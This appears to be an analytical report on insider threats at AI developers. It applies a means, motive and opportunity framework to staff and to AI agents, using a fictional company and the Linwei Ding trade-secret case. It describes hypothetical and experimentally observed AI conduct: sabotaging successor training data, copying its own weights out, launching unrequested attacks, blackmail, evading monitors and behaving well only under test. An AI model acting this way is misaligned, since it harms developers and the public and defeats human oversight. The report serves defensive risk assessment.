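# Insider threats at AI developers: assessing means, motive and opportunity in staff and AI systems

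## Background: insider threats and the three factors

An insider is a person or AI system that an organisation has given access to its systems, information or premises. An insider threat is the possibility that an insider will use that access to cause harm. At an AI developer, insiders include employees, contractors and executives (staff insiders) and the AI systems that the company uses in its own work (AI insiders). Security practitioners have decades of experience with staff insiders but very little with AI insiders. Several groups assess both by asking, as detectives do about a suspect, whether the insider has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

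Researchers often start from a definition published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which covers only people. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. Including former staff matters because an engineer who left last month still knows how the systems fit together. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies ideas from personnel security to AI and bases its definition on trust. An organisation trusts someone by giving them access to things it values, and the insider betrays that trust by using the access, or intending to use it, in ways that could cause harm. The paper adds that the same definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

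*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the official US definitions to two elements, authorised access and action that does damage, whether or not the damage is intended. An AI system can satisfy both, but most of the official texts refer to "a person" or "personnel", so agency programmes based on them may not cover AI systems. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026 and added guidance on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, though such guidance does not necessarily treat AI systems as insiders.

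### Kinds of insider

Malicious insiders do harm on purpose. CISA describes their motives as personal gain or a grievance, often over a missed promotion, a bonus or a dismissal. Negligent insiders know the security rules and ignore them, for example by letting someone follow them through a secure entrance. CISA distinguishes accidents from negligence. An employee who mistypes an address and sends a confidential file to a competitor has not chosen to ignore a rule. Organisations can make such errors rarer but cannot eliminate them.

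Other insiders act under someone else's influence. In *Understanding Insider Threat*, Nurse, Buckley and colleagues (2014) describe three ways an outsider can get an insider's help. The insider may agree to help, perhaps for money, or may give in to blackmail. The insider may also help unknowingly after falling for a phishing message, such as a fake email that tricks its reader into handing over a password.

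Martin and Mercer rate each insider on five separate scales: from unwitting to deliberate, from self-directed to directed by an outsider, how well the insider conceals the acts, whether the inclination to do harm arose before or after joining, and how much access the role already provides. A coerced insider sits near the deliberate end of the first scale and the outsider-directed end of the second, a combination that a simple split between malicious and innocent people cannot represent.

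Renaud, Warkentin and colleagues (2023), in *VISTA*, a classification of insider threats, object to that simple split because different insiders need different remedies. Better training helps an employee who does not know the rules. An employee who knows them and cuts corners needs some push to comply, and neither measure is likely to deter someone who intends harm. Whistleblowers, who disclose information because they believe that the organisation is doing wrong, fit on neither side of the split. For them, Renaud and colleagues propose that the organisation deal with whatever troubled them.

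AI insiders fall into roughly the same groups. An AI system can make a mistake, such as putting confidential material where the wrong people can read it. Someone inside or outside the company can manipulate it. It can also pursue a goal that its developer never intended, though the comparison with people is contentious in this case. Martin and Mercer argued in April 2025 that language models lack deceitful intent in the human sense, and that apparent calculated deceit may be a by-product of statistical prediction applied to ambiguous instructions. Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

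An AI system may well cause the same damage as a member of staff, for example by leaking a file, but it would not do so out of resentment over an unpaid bonus. Motive for an AI system can instead be defined by conduct, as a tendency to act against its developer's intentions. An assessor can look for this tendency without settling the dispute over whether real intent lies behind it.

### Why insiders are harder to stop than outsiders

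Most of a company's security spending goes into keeping outsiders out, but an insider already has a valid account. Martin and Mercer list further advantages: colleagues trust insiders, insiders understand the organisation and its security arrangements, and some have authority over other people. Insiders also tend to accumulate more access than their role provides. Martin and Mercer judge that the insiders who could do the most harm are those whom a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, has recruited and directs. These insiders have the outside party's resources as well as the advantages of their own position.

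Insider threats are also hard to recognise. In an ordinary week, a researcher at an AI developer may copy very large files, change training code and start long computing jobs, and a thief or saboteur might do the same things. A practitioner made the general point in Security Magazine that when someone logs in with legitimate credentials, a defender can hardly tell malice from an honest mistake or from an outsider using a stolen account. This is trade-press opinion and therefore weak evidence, but it fits the cases.

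One of those cases, which Nurse and colleagues take from the files of Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, involved a tax office manager who issued more than 200 fraudulent cheques, worth millions of dollars, over 18 years. She knew the office's systems in detail and had helped to design the new one. Her own department kept handwritten paper records, which she could easily alter. She enjoyed playing the benefactor to her co-workers and said her money was an inheritance. All three factors are plain in hindsight, but for 18 years she looked like an experienced manager doing her job. The person who finally raised the alarm was an outsider, a bank teller who thought a cheque for more than $400,000 looked odd.

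Screening people before they join helps less than one might hope. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became active only after joining, and that people who arrive with hostile plans are less common. (They are also candid that personnel security rests on customs and practices with only a limited basis in evidence, and that it is immature beside cyber security.)

It is hard to say what share of security incidents insiders cause. Nurse and colleagues cite a Clearswift survey that attributed 58 per cent of reported incidents to insider threats. Renaud and colleagues cite a Kaspersky finding that employees caused 22 per cent of data leaks and cyberattacks caused 23 per cent. The two figures measure different things, and both come from companies that sell security products. Many cases are also never counted, because the organisation doesn't notice them or keeps quiet to protect its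 reputation. The figures still support the view that insider incidents are not rare, and Nurse and colleagues add that accidents are probably the most common kind.

### From criminal investigation to security

After a crime, detectives use means, motive and opportunity to narrow a list of suspects. Someone who lacked the skill, had no reason to commit the crime, or was in another city drops down the list, and whoever remains deserves a closer look. These factors do not prove guilt. Common-law courts generally do not even require the prosecution to establish a motive, only that the accused committed the act with the state of mind the offence requires.

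A criminal investigator starts with a known act and looks for the culprit, whereas a security assessor starts with a known set of insiders and considers many harmful acts that have not happened, most of which never will. The assessor has to judge means, motive and opportunity for a particular harm, because a person with ample means to leak a document may have none to corrupt the training of an AI model. Here, means is the skill, tools and resources needed to carry out a harmful act, including the ability to hide it. Motive is the inclination to carry it out. Opportunity is the chance to carry it out, given access rights, monitoring and other safeguards.

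Other fields arrived at neighbouring schemes, and the differences between them are instructive.

The criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed imprisoned embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953) and concluded that people in positions of financial trust violate that trust when they have a money problem they feel unable to share with anyone, see that they could secretly solve it by abusing their position, and can justify doing so while still thinking of themselves as honest ("I was only borrowing it"). Later writers on fraud turned this into the fraud triangle of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. The triangle reasonably leaves out means, since a bookkeeper who can keep accounts can generally falsify them, and it splits motive into pressure and rationalisation. Many people are under pressure, but on Cressey's account they don't steal unless they can also justify the theft to themselves.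 A well-known weakness of his evidence is that he interviewed people who had stolen and not people with the same troubles who hadn't.

Intelligence analysts often use a shorter formula, in which threat equals capability times intent. The political scientist J. David Singer gave an early version in a 1958 article on how states judge one another, *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*. Because the formula multiplies, an ally with missiles and a bitter enemy with no weapons both score zero. The formula has no term for opportunity, which may not matter for a foreign army, since nobody grants it access to the battlefield. But an organisation grants insiders their access and can revoke it, so for insiders the formula omits the factor the organisation controls most directly.

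Computer security researchers have produced longer lists of factors. *An Insider Threat Model for Adversary Simulation* (2000), by Bradley Wood of the research institute SRI International, was written for people who play the insider in security exercises. It describes the insider by eight attributes: access, knowledge, privileges, skills, risk, tactics, motivation and process. Knowledge and skills make up most of means, while access and privileges belong to opportunity. Risk is missing from the three factors. Wood's insider is afraid of discovery and so will pass up chances that a reckless person would take. The list describes the attacker and covers little about the defences, so monitoring matters mainly through the insider's fear of it.

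Eugene Schultz's *A Framework for Understanding and Predicting Insider Attacks* (2002) notes an existing model of capability, motive and opportunity, then proposes signs that a defender might observe before or during an attack. They include deliberate markers left by the attacker, meaningful errors, preparatory behaviour, patterns of use that recur across several systems, things the person says, and personality traits. Schultz suggested predicting attacks by weighting these signs and adding them up in a regression equation. The signs give defenders something to watch for, which the three factors alone do not. But the weights have to come from data, and known insider attacks are few and vary a great deal. A sign may also show that someone is planning an attack without showing whether they could carry it out.

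Nurse and colleagues derived their categories from 80 insider incidents, which they collected from CERT, a UK government security centre and news reports. They noted recurring themes and looked for links between them, aiming for at least 70 per cent agreement with the data before accepting a link. They then coded 99 further cases and found that they already had most of the concepts they needed. The resulting categories include skill set, opportunity and motivation under those names. For instance, a police employee who sold fraudulent driving licences had the opportunity because the job came with access to the licence database.

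Besides these elements, the framework describes how a person comes to act. A precipitating event, such as a dismissal, a divorce or a rival's job offer, can prompt someone to act. Even a rumour can be enough. One systems administrator started building a logic bomb (code that does damage when some condition is met) after hearing that bonuses would be lower. Personality and past behaviour also matter, and a person's psychological state and attitude to work affect their motivation. The framework puts accidents under a separate heading because an employee who loses a memory stick, for example, has no motive in the usual sense.

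Nurse and colleagues describe an attack as having an objective and a sequence of steps, each with its own goal. A theft of company secrets might run from gathering intelligence, through recruiting accomplices and reaching restricted data, to removing the data and covering the traces. The framework links every step to the asset at stake and to the weakness that makes the step possible. Nurse and colleagues compare this with the "kill chain" that analysts use for outside attacks, in which a failure at any stage disrupts the whole attack. A single overall verdict on opportunity can mislead, because an insider may be well placed to complete the early steps but have almost no chance of completing the last. Nurse and colleagues do not offer the framework as a way to predict attacks, and they say that it does not show how strong a wish for revenge has to be before someone acts on it.

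### The terms needed for AI systems

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. The weights are the developer's most expensive asset. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware and train away its safety measures, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights or data out of the developer's control.

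Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them at all. This is called internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies and regulators, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. It also reports that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities to find and exploit software flaws, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Internally deployed models tend to be more capable than any on sale, they may have access to training infrastructure and security controls, and few people outside the company can examine them.

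Some staff can also use helpful-only models, versions without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. These versions have legitimate uses. For example, it is hard to measure how much a model could help someone with dangerous biology if the model refuses to answer, and Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of that kind. But access to the same version would considerably increase a malicious employee's means to cause harm.

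An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code, over many steps. Agents make it reasonable to speak of AI insiders, because an agent that edits the company's code has access rights it can misuse, while a chatbot that answers questions can only mislead its reader. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developer intended. It need not look sinister, and a model that writes code to pass the tests without doing the job is already misaligned.

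### How the factors reached AI developers

The immediate source of the three-factor model is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Delaney and colleagues published their guide on 27 April 2026 and credit the model to METR work that was then forthcoming, presumably the *Frontier Risk Report* released the following month. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) organises that assessment, which covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, around three questions: what actions the agents were capable of, whether they would attempt harmful ones, and whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards.

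The three factors also come from British personnel security. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the UK's National Protective Security Authority treats capability, opportunity and motivation as the necessary precursors of malign behaviour. The paper compares the authority's guidance with a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use) for an AI system that might scheme against its operators. The safety case dealt with capability and opportunity but covered motivation only briefly. This gap matters because an AI agent with no motivation to scheme may never attempt the harmful actions that the rest of the argument aims to rule out.

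Delaney and colleagues applied METR's factors to staff as well as to AI systems. They use "insider threats" only for people and call the AI equivalent "autonomous AI misbehavior", but they ask the same three questions about both. Means is whether the model or person has the technical ability to cause the harm and to do it covertly. Motive is whether they are inclined to cause it. Opportunity is whether they could get the chance to do it undetected, given the access controls, permissions and monitoring in place. Skill at evading a monitor is part of means and the quality of the monitor is part of opportunity, so an assessor can hardly judge one without some view of the other.

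The threats from staff and from AI systems also interact. An employee's means now include whatever the company's internal models can do for them, so a more capable model can make a staff insider more dangerous even if the model never acts against anyone's wishes. The comparison with the British guidance also showed that the safety case had not considered that an AI system might raise the skills of a malign employee, influence employees for the worse, or open the company's systems to an outsider.

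## Setting the scope: insiders, assets and harms

An assessor begins by listing the insiders, the assets they could steal or damage, and the harms that would follow. This section and later ones use a fictional developer, Calder, as an example. Calder has 5,000 staff, including contractors. Of these, 200 can access the weights of its models and 60 can use helpful-only versions. Calder also runs 100 agents, all copies of one model, with write access to the code and data in its training systems.

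### Listing the insiders

The length of Calder's list depends on how "insider" is defined. Martin and Mercer recount that the UK's National Protective Security Authority used to define an insider as a person who exploits their access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. In 2023 the authority widened the term to cover much the same people as CISA's definition, including former staff. Calder's list might be empty under the old definition, but it has more than 5,000 names under the new one. Martin and Mercer keep to the narrower sense, which suits an investigator who already has a suspect. An assessor doesn't know in advance who will betray the company, so the wider definition is the better starting point.

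Nobody can examine 5,000 people closely, so the assessor ranks them by access. Delaney and colleagues recommend counting how many employees and contractors can query an internal model, how many can fine-tune it (train it further on examples of their choosing) and how many can access its weights, with a separate count for helpful-only versions. Some of Calder's staff may have both weight access and helpful-only access, so between 200 and 260 people have at least one of the two, or at most about 5 per cent of the workforce. A developer can also reduce that number. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that a 2024 report from the research institute RAND prioritised reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems.

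Job titles are a poor guide to who belongs near the top. A systems administrator may never read a research paper but can often create accounts and change permissions, including their own. Junior staff matter too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US research programme on hidden flaws planted in AI models, mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by altering code. (The story comes from a Chinese news source that Reuters cited, and few details are public.)

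Contractors and remote workers may be listed under false names. *AI Security Priorities* describes foreign states that seek access to American AI companies by using stolen identities and AI-generated images to get hired remotely, and warns that ordinary background checks may not catch them. Calder's assessor should therefore record how the company verified the identity of each person with sensitive access, as well as what that person can do.

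### Listing the assets

CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* counts personnel, facilities, information, equipment, networks and systems among an organisation's resources. An AI developer needs a more specific list. Model weights come first, including those of unreleased models and of retired models that are still highly capable. Training code and training data belong on the list because a change to either can affect every model the company trains afterwards. Evaluations, the tests developers use to judge what a model can do and whether it is safe, are less valuable to steal and easier to overlook, but someone who can falsify their results can make a dangerous model look harmless. Security controls and monitoring systems belong on the list because tampering with them can also hide a danger. Helpful-only models belong there because they would carry out harmful requests for anyone who asked.

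For each asset, the assessor notes who can read it, change it or delete it. Someone who can only read the weights could steal them, while someone who can only change the training code could corrupt the next model but not steal the current one. Calder's 100 agents have write access to the training systems, but the assessor can't tell from that alone whether they can also copy the weights and so steal the current model.

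Delaney and colleagues point out that an internal model is both a target for a malicious employee and a tool that increases the damage the employee can do. If the company also runs the model as an agent, it should be listed as an insider.

### Two kinds of insider and three harms

Delaney and colleagues divide the threats from internal AI use by whether the actor is an AI system acting on its own initiative or an employee or contractor with privileged access. Either can cause any of three harms, which gives six combinations. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

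| Harm | Staff insider | AI insider |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of AI research | An engineer alters training code to weaken the next model's safety training | An agent writes subtly corrupted training data for its successor |
| Catastrophic misuse | A researcher uses a helpful-only model to help design a biological weapon | An agent starts a large cyberattack that nobody asked for |
| Exfiltration of weights | An administrator copies the weights for a foreign state | An agent copies its own weights to an outside server |

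Sabotage by insiders here includes damaging equipment, undermining safety research, corrupting the exercises used to train a model, and tampering with the AI systems that grade its answers. Delaney and colleagues expect such damage to be hard to detect and to compound, because developers increasingly use one generation of models to help build the next.

Misuse directly harms people outside the company, through a weapon or a cyberattack, without the model leaving the company. Their description of this harm mentions only "people within AI companies", although they also list it among the possible results of misbehaviour by an AI system. The word "misuse" fits that case poorly, because an agent that launches an attack by itself has no user misusing it. An assessor is concerned with the attack, whether a person or an AI system starts it.

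Exfiltration differs from both because the developer loses control of the model. The developer's monitoring does not cover the copy, which a rival could use to speed up its own AI research.

The kinds of insider can also combine. For example, a spy on the staff might manipulate an agent that has permissions the spy lacks. An assessor who fills in the six cells separately can miss this case, so it deserves its own entry.

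The six cells leave out some of what an insider could do. Delaney and colleagues exclude harm that staff cause without using, stealing or altering an internal model, such as selling customer records or assaulting a colleague. Ordinary security programmes already deal with such cases. The omission of stolen research secrets, such as an unpublished training method, is more serious, because a rival with plenty of computing power might value the method more than the weights. This report's broader definition of exfiltration covers the theft of these secrets because it includes data as well as weights.

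### Which AI systems to include

A large developer may have hundreds of experimental models at once, and most hardly differ from models that it has already assessed. Delaney and colleagues propose a rule for choosing among them: an internal system is in scope if it poses a higher risk than any system the developer has released to the public. They give three grounds on which it might:

- it is more capable, for example because it belongs to the next generation;
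- it has fewer safety and oversight features, as a helpful-only model does;
- the developer trained it in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out, for example so that it reasons in strings of numbers that people cannot read.

Adding one tool or fixing a bug does not bring a system into scope, though many small changes can together make it riskier. When several similar models are in use, the developer can assess the riskiest one and explain why the conclusions apply to the others.

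The rule is based on marginal risk, the risk that an internal model adds to what publicly available systems already pose. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, instead covers models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training. A fixed threshold is easier to check, but only the marginal-risk rule would cover a model below that threshold if its developer removed the safeguards.

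The relative rule has weaknesses too. It compares a developer's internal systems with that developer's own releases, so a company that has already released a dangerous model sets itself a low standard. The three grounds also omit access, even though Delaney and colleagues elsewhere name "expanded access" among the features that make internal use riskier. Suppose Calder sells the model that runs its 100 agents, with the same safeguards. Unlike customers' copies, the agents can access Calder's training systems, yet on the three grounds alone they would be out of scope. An assessor should treat unusual access as a fourth ground.

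The rule also picks out systems whose use needs a report, and these are not quite the same as the assets that need protection. Most companies that sell access to a model keep its weights secret. Theft of those weights would be serious even if the public had long been able to use the model, so the weights stay on Calder's list of assets whatever the rule implies about the model's use.

### Outside hackers and accidents

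Delaney and colleagues leave out hackers who break in from outside, unless they collude with an insider. They reason that stealing an internally deployed model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a publicly deployed one, and may be harder, so internal use adds little to the risk of theft. The exclusion is sensible for an assessment of insiders, but Calder should still count an outsider who tricks an employee into giving up a password, because that outsider then has the employee's access. Delaney and colleagues do ask developers to report how they train staff to recognise such tricks.

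Excluding accidents is harder to defend. Delaney and colleagues consider only intentional or goal-directed risks, so they leave out cases such as a model that writes faulty code because the task is too hard for it. CISA includes complacent and unintentional acts in its definition of insider threat, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) uses the same broad description when reporting the September revision. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, apply the broad definition to AI systems and count a model's accidental disclosure of secrets as insider risk.

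There are good reasons to leave accidents out. Careless people do damage more or less at random, so a company can estimate the rate from past errors and design for it. A malicious person looks for a moment when a safeguard is off and for the asset where an attack would do the most harm. A safeguard that stops 99 in 100 careless mistakes may stop far fewer deliberate attempts. An assessor who pools the two will get an average that is accurate for neither and makes the company look better protected against malice than it is. Accidents also involve no motive to assess.

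But a careless insider can do the same damage as a malicious one. If a tired engineer at Calder puts the weights in a publicly readable folder, strangers can copy them and the company cannot get them back. Industry research cited in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) found that 77 per cent of organisations had lost data through insiders within 18 months. Carl Windsor, the security chief of Fortinet, told the publication that most such losses come from routine negligence, such as a file sent to the wrong address. Fortinet sells security products, so he has an interest in the matter. Senior people make these mistakes too. SecureWorld recalls that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT.

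Excluding accidents matters more for some harms than for others. People rarely design biological weapons by accident, so an assessor of catastrophic misuse can ignore accidents with little loss. For exfiltration, a careless act can do as much harm as theft. Sabotage lies in between, because a bug can spoil a training run as thoroughly as a saboteur can, but nobody is deliberately hiding it from the people looking for it.

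With AI systems, the line between accident and intent is unclear. Delaney and colleagues separate misbehaviour from a bug by asking whether the model intentionally pursued goals contrary to the developer's intentions. An assessor usually cannot answer that at the start. If one of Calder's agents deletes a set of safety tests, it may have misread its instructions, or it may tend to remove obstacles to finishing its task. A company that files the event under accidents before investigating loses evidence about motive. Delaney and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to report anomalous behaviour by models even where nobody has confirmed misalignment, and security violations by staff whether or not anyone has established malice.

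Calder should include accidents when it assesses opportunity but not when it assesses motive. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights guards against both theft and mistakes by tired engineers, and the company should count both benefits. It should log every unexplained event and investigate before deciding whether the event was an accident.

Developers sometimes exclude a threat because they cannot stop it. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which puts sophisticated insiders "out of scope" for ASL-3, one of the company's security standards, because defending against them would take investments beyond what it had achieved. A security standard can reasonably have such limits, and it is useful to disclose them, but a risk assessment should still include the threats a developer cannot stop. An employee who works with a foreign intelligence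 service belongs on Calder's list even if the company has to record that it could not stop them.

### Executives as insiders

Executives are employees, so the taxonomy nominally covers them. But much of the evidence that Delaney and colleagues ask for, such as background checks before hiring and rules on who may use which model, depends on somebody more senior setting the limits. Calder's chief executive may have no account that can reach the weights, but can order the security team to create one, exempt a project from monitoring, or dismiss an administrator who refuses. A list based only on access rights would miss this power. The acting director of CISA had a temporary exception to use ChatGPT, and a company's chief executive can often grant exceptions to anyone, including themselves.

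*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why insider threats at AI developers could matter far beyond the companies themselves. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of the work these people do, so a small group could act without persuading anyone else. The paper identifies three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. Someone could train a model to hold a secret loyalty that ordinary testing does not reveal, and the model might pass that loyalty on to later models it helps to build. A few people could also keep exclusive access to AI systems that are exceptionally good at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

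The heads of an AI developer are unusually well placed to install a secret loyalty or to keep a powerful model for themselves. A secret loyalty is a form of sabotage and private use of such a model is a form of misuse, so the three harms already cover both. CISA defines insider threat as harm to the organisation, but the taxonomy also needs to include harm to people outside it, because a chief executive who used the company's models to gain political power might make the company richer.

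An executive who waives a rule is often using authority, not abusing it, because companies need exceptions and most have innocent reasons. But an executive's authority comes from the board and the law, and it has limits. The paper's argument rests on scenarios and the history of ordinary coups, not on any case at an AI developer. It therefore gives an assessor little help in estimating how likely such an act is, but enough reason to add a dozen names to a list of 260.

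For each safeguard, Calder's assessor should record who can suspend it and whether that person can do so alone. Multi-party authorisation requires more than one person or system to approve a sensitive action. It limits an executive only if at least one approver, perhaps a board member, does not depend on the executive for a job.

### Whether an AI system counts as an insider

Martin and Mercer first argued that AI systems can be insiders in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a short commentary published in January 2025 by RUSI, a British defence think tank. They complained that security practitioners were mostly not thinking about AI and that AI experts were mostly not thinking about insiders. Their longer paper adds that many of the measures organisations use on people have a counterpart for AI systems. An employer reads a CV, and a developer can read a model card, which describes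 what a model is for and how it performed in tests. After admitting either kind of insider, an organisation needs access controls, monitoring and a way to investigate suspicions. Both kinds can also gain access gradually. Employees keep old permissions when they change jobs, and an AI system might persuade an administrator that it needs new ones to finish its work. Checks on identity documents and criminal records are among the few measures with no direct equivalent for AI.

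Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models can pose an insider threat because they have authorised access and are capable of doing damage. The US military now runs models on classified networks, and in experiments models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights. They caution that behaviour in adversarial tests does not show how a model will behave at work. They also suggest that AI systems may pose a higher risk than people, because governments have programmes to monitor people but have not extended them to AI.

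The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which Delaney and colleagues quote, requires the companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, expressly including exfiltration or sabotage "carried out by models". The revised American guide, from CISA, is narrower. According to SecureWorld, its new material on AI covers only the use of AI to deceive employees.

Calder should manage an agent as it would any other program, by giving it the fewest permissions it needs and watching its account. But ordinary software carries out steps that a programmer wrote, while an agent works out its own steps towards a goal. Two agents with identical permissions may use them quite differently, so the assessor has to ask what each is inclined to do as well as what it is allowed to do. This is the main reason for calling an AI system an insider, even if the inclination is nothing like a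 human motive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that such an assessment is feasible, since it reaches separate judgements about the means and the overall threat from agents inside four developers.

The analogy between AI agents and employees fails in ways that affect how an assessor should work. If 100 employees have access to the training systems, one may be dishonest and the other 99 may notice. Calder's 100 agents share one set of weights, so a harmful tendency in one is probably present in all, which greatly affects any calculation of risk.

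Deterrence also works differently for AI systems. Fear of dismissal or prison helps stop many people from stealing from their employers. Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear whether an AI system can be meaningfully accountable. They list decommissioning as the equivalent of a disciplinary sanction, but doubt that a language model would turn hostile because its operator planned to switch it off. If a model is not troubled by that prospect, decommissioning removes one bad insider but does not deter others. The deterrence they propose is aimed at outsiders who might try to recruit or manipulate an AI system.

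They also think an AI system is less likely than a resentful former employee to be able to keep causing harm after an organisation removes it. That seems right for a company that rents a model and cancels the contract, but it is too optimistic for a developer, because a copy of the weights that is already outside the company will keep running after Calder shuts down the original.

Other differences favour the developer. Martin and Mercer suggest that, with enough resources, testers might evaluate a language model in a day, whereas reliably judging a person's trustworthiness takes much longer. Calder can put its model through the same temptation thousands of times with small variations, which no employee would tolerate, and can retrain it if the results are bad. These advantages are limited because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. They also belong mainly to developers,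 whereas Pistillo and colleagues wrote for government agencies, which generally use models that somebody else trained. Their claim that AI systems and people pose "functionally indistinguishable" insider risk is a fair description of the damage, but a poor guide to the remedy for a company that can examine its model's internals and modify them.

Calder should therefore list its agents in two layers. The upper layer is a single entry for the model, with its training history and test results, because means and motive depend largely on the weights that all 100 agents share. The lower layer has a separate entry for each agent's tasks, tools and permissions, because opportunity can vary between agents. When Calder upgrades the model, the 100 lower entries may stay the same, but the assessor has to start the upper one again because all 100 agents have switched to a new and untried model at once.

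## Learning from known cases involving staff

Calder's assessor now has a list of insiders, assets and harms. Past cases can give some idea of what an attack looks like and which of the three factors investigators established afterwards. Four cases involving staff at AI developers are public in some detail, but the evidence behind them varies a great deal. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, formerly of Google, and a judge then threw out half of the verdict. Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, is awaiting trial and is presumed innocent. Most of the public information about the other two, an intern at ByteDance and an engineer at xAI, comes from the companies that accused them.

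### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and the job gave him access to confidential documents about its supercomputing data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he first uploaded such documents to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and last did so on 2 May 2023. EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, a repost of a Justice Department release, lists the documents' subjects as Google's AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into one machine for training large models, but does not list model weights.

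Around June 2022, a few weeks after the first upload, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer at Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. By May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In November 2023 he circulated a document claiming that Zhisuan needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. The next month he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer, and he left Google less than two weeks later.

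According to the original indictment, Google noticed a further upload in early December 2023, while Ding was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work. Google learned only at the end of the month, after he had resigned, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

Reports give three figures for how much he took, and Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* lists all three. Prosecutors first alleged that he took more than 500 confidential files, then more than 1,000 unique files in the revised indictment of February 2025. At trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. The rise from 500 to 1,000 reflects a broader accusation, and the last figure counts pages instead of files, so the increase doesn't mean that he kept taking more. Some reports still used the figure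 of 500 when the judge sentenced him.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria had already ruled, Courthouse News reported, that a foreign government did not have to sponsor the theft, which made the charge easier to prove than its name suggests. Even under that ruling, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. He let the theft convictions stand.

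MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. The judge also acquitted him because the prosecution could not show that he had a wider purpose when he made the uploads covered by the counts, between May 2022 and April 2023. The evidence of that purpose dated from September to December 2023.

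On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding was also fined, but Miller gives the amount as $2,500 and Business Today as $25,000. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, partly to deter others in Silicon Valley, according to the Vietnamese outlet Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, while the defence had asked for three months of home confinement.

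Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, saying that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in the theft or benefited from it. MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The sanctions are a US government decision and do not add to what a court has found.

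Ding's means were modest. He already had access to the documents, and copying them took no special skill. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in August, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and "systematic, brazen" at sentencing. Both descriptions can be accurate if Ding was persistent but unskilled. His job gave him the opportunity, which lasted about a year without anyone stopping him.

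His motive is clearer than the acquittals suggest. Under American law, theft of trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, so the surviving convictions depended on proof of that intent. He wanted to be a successful founder. In a slide from his pitch to investors, described by The Wire China, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms on that scale. The acquittals mean only that the prosecution failed to prove he also meant to help the Chinese state.

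### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

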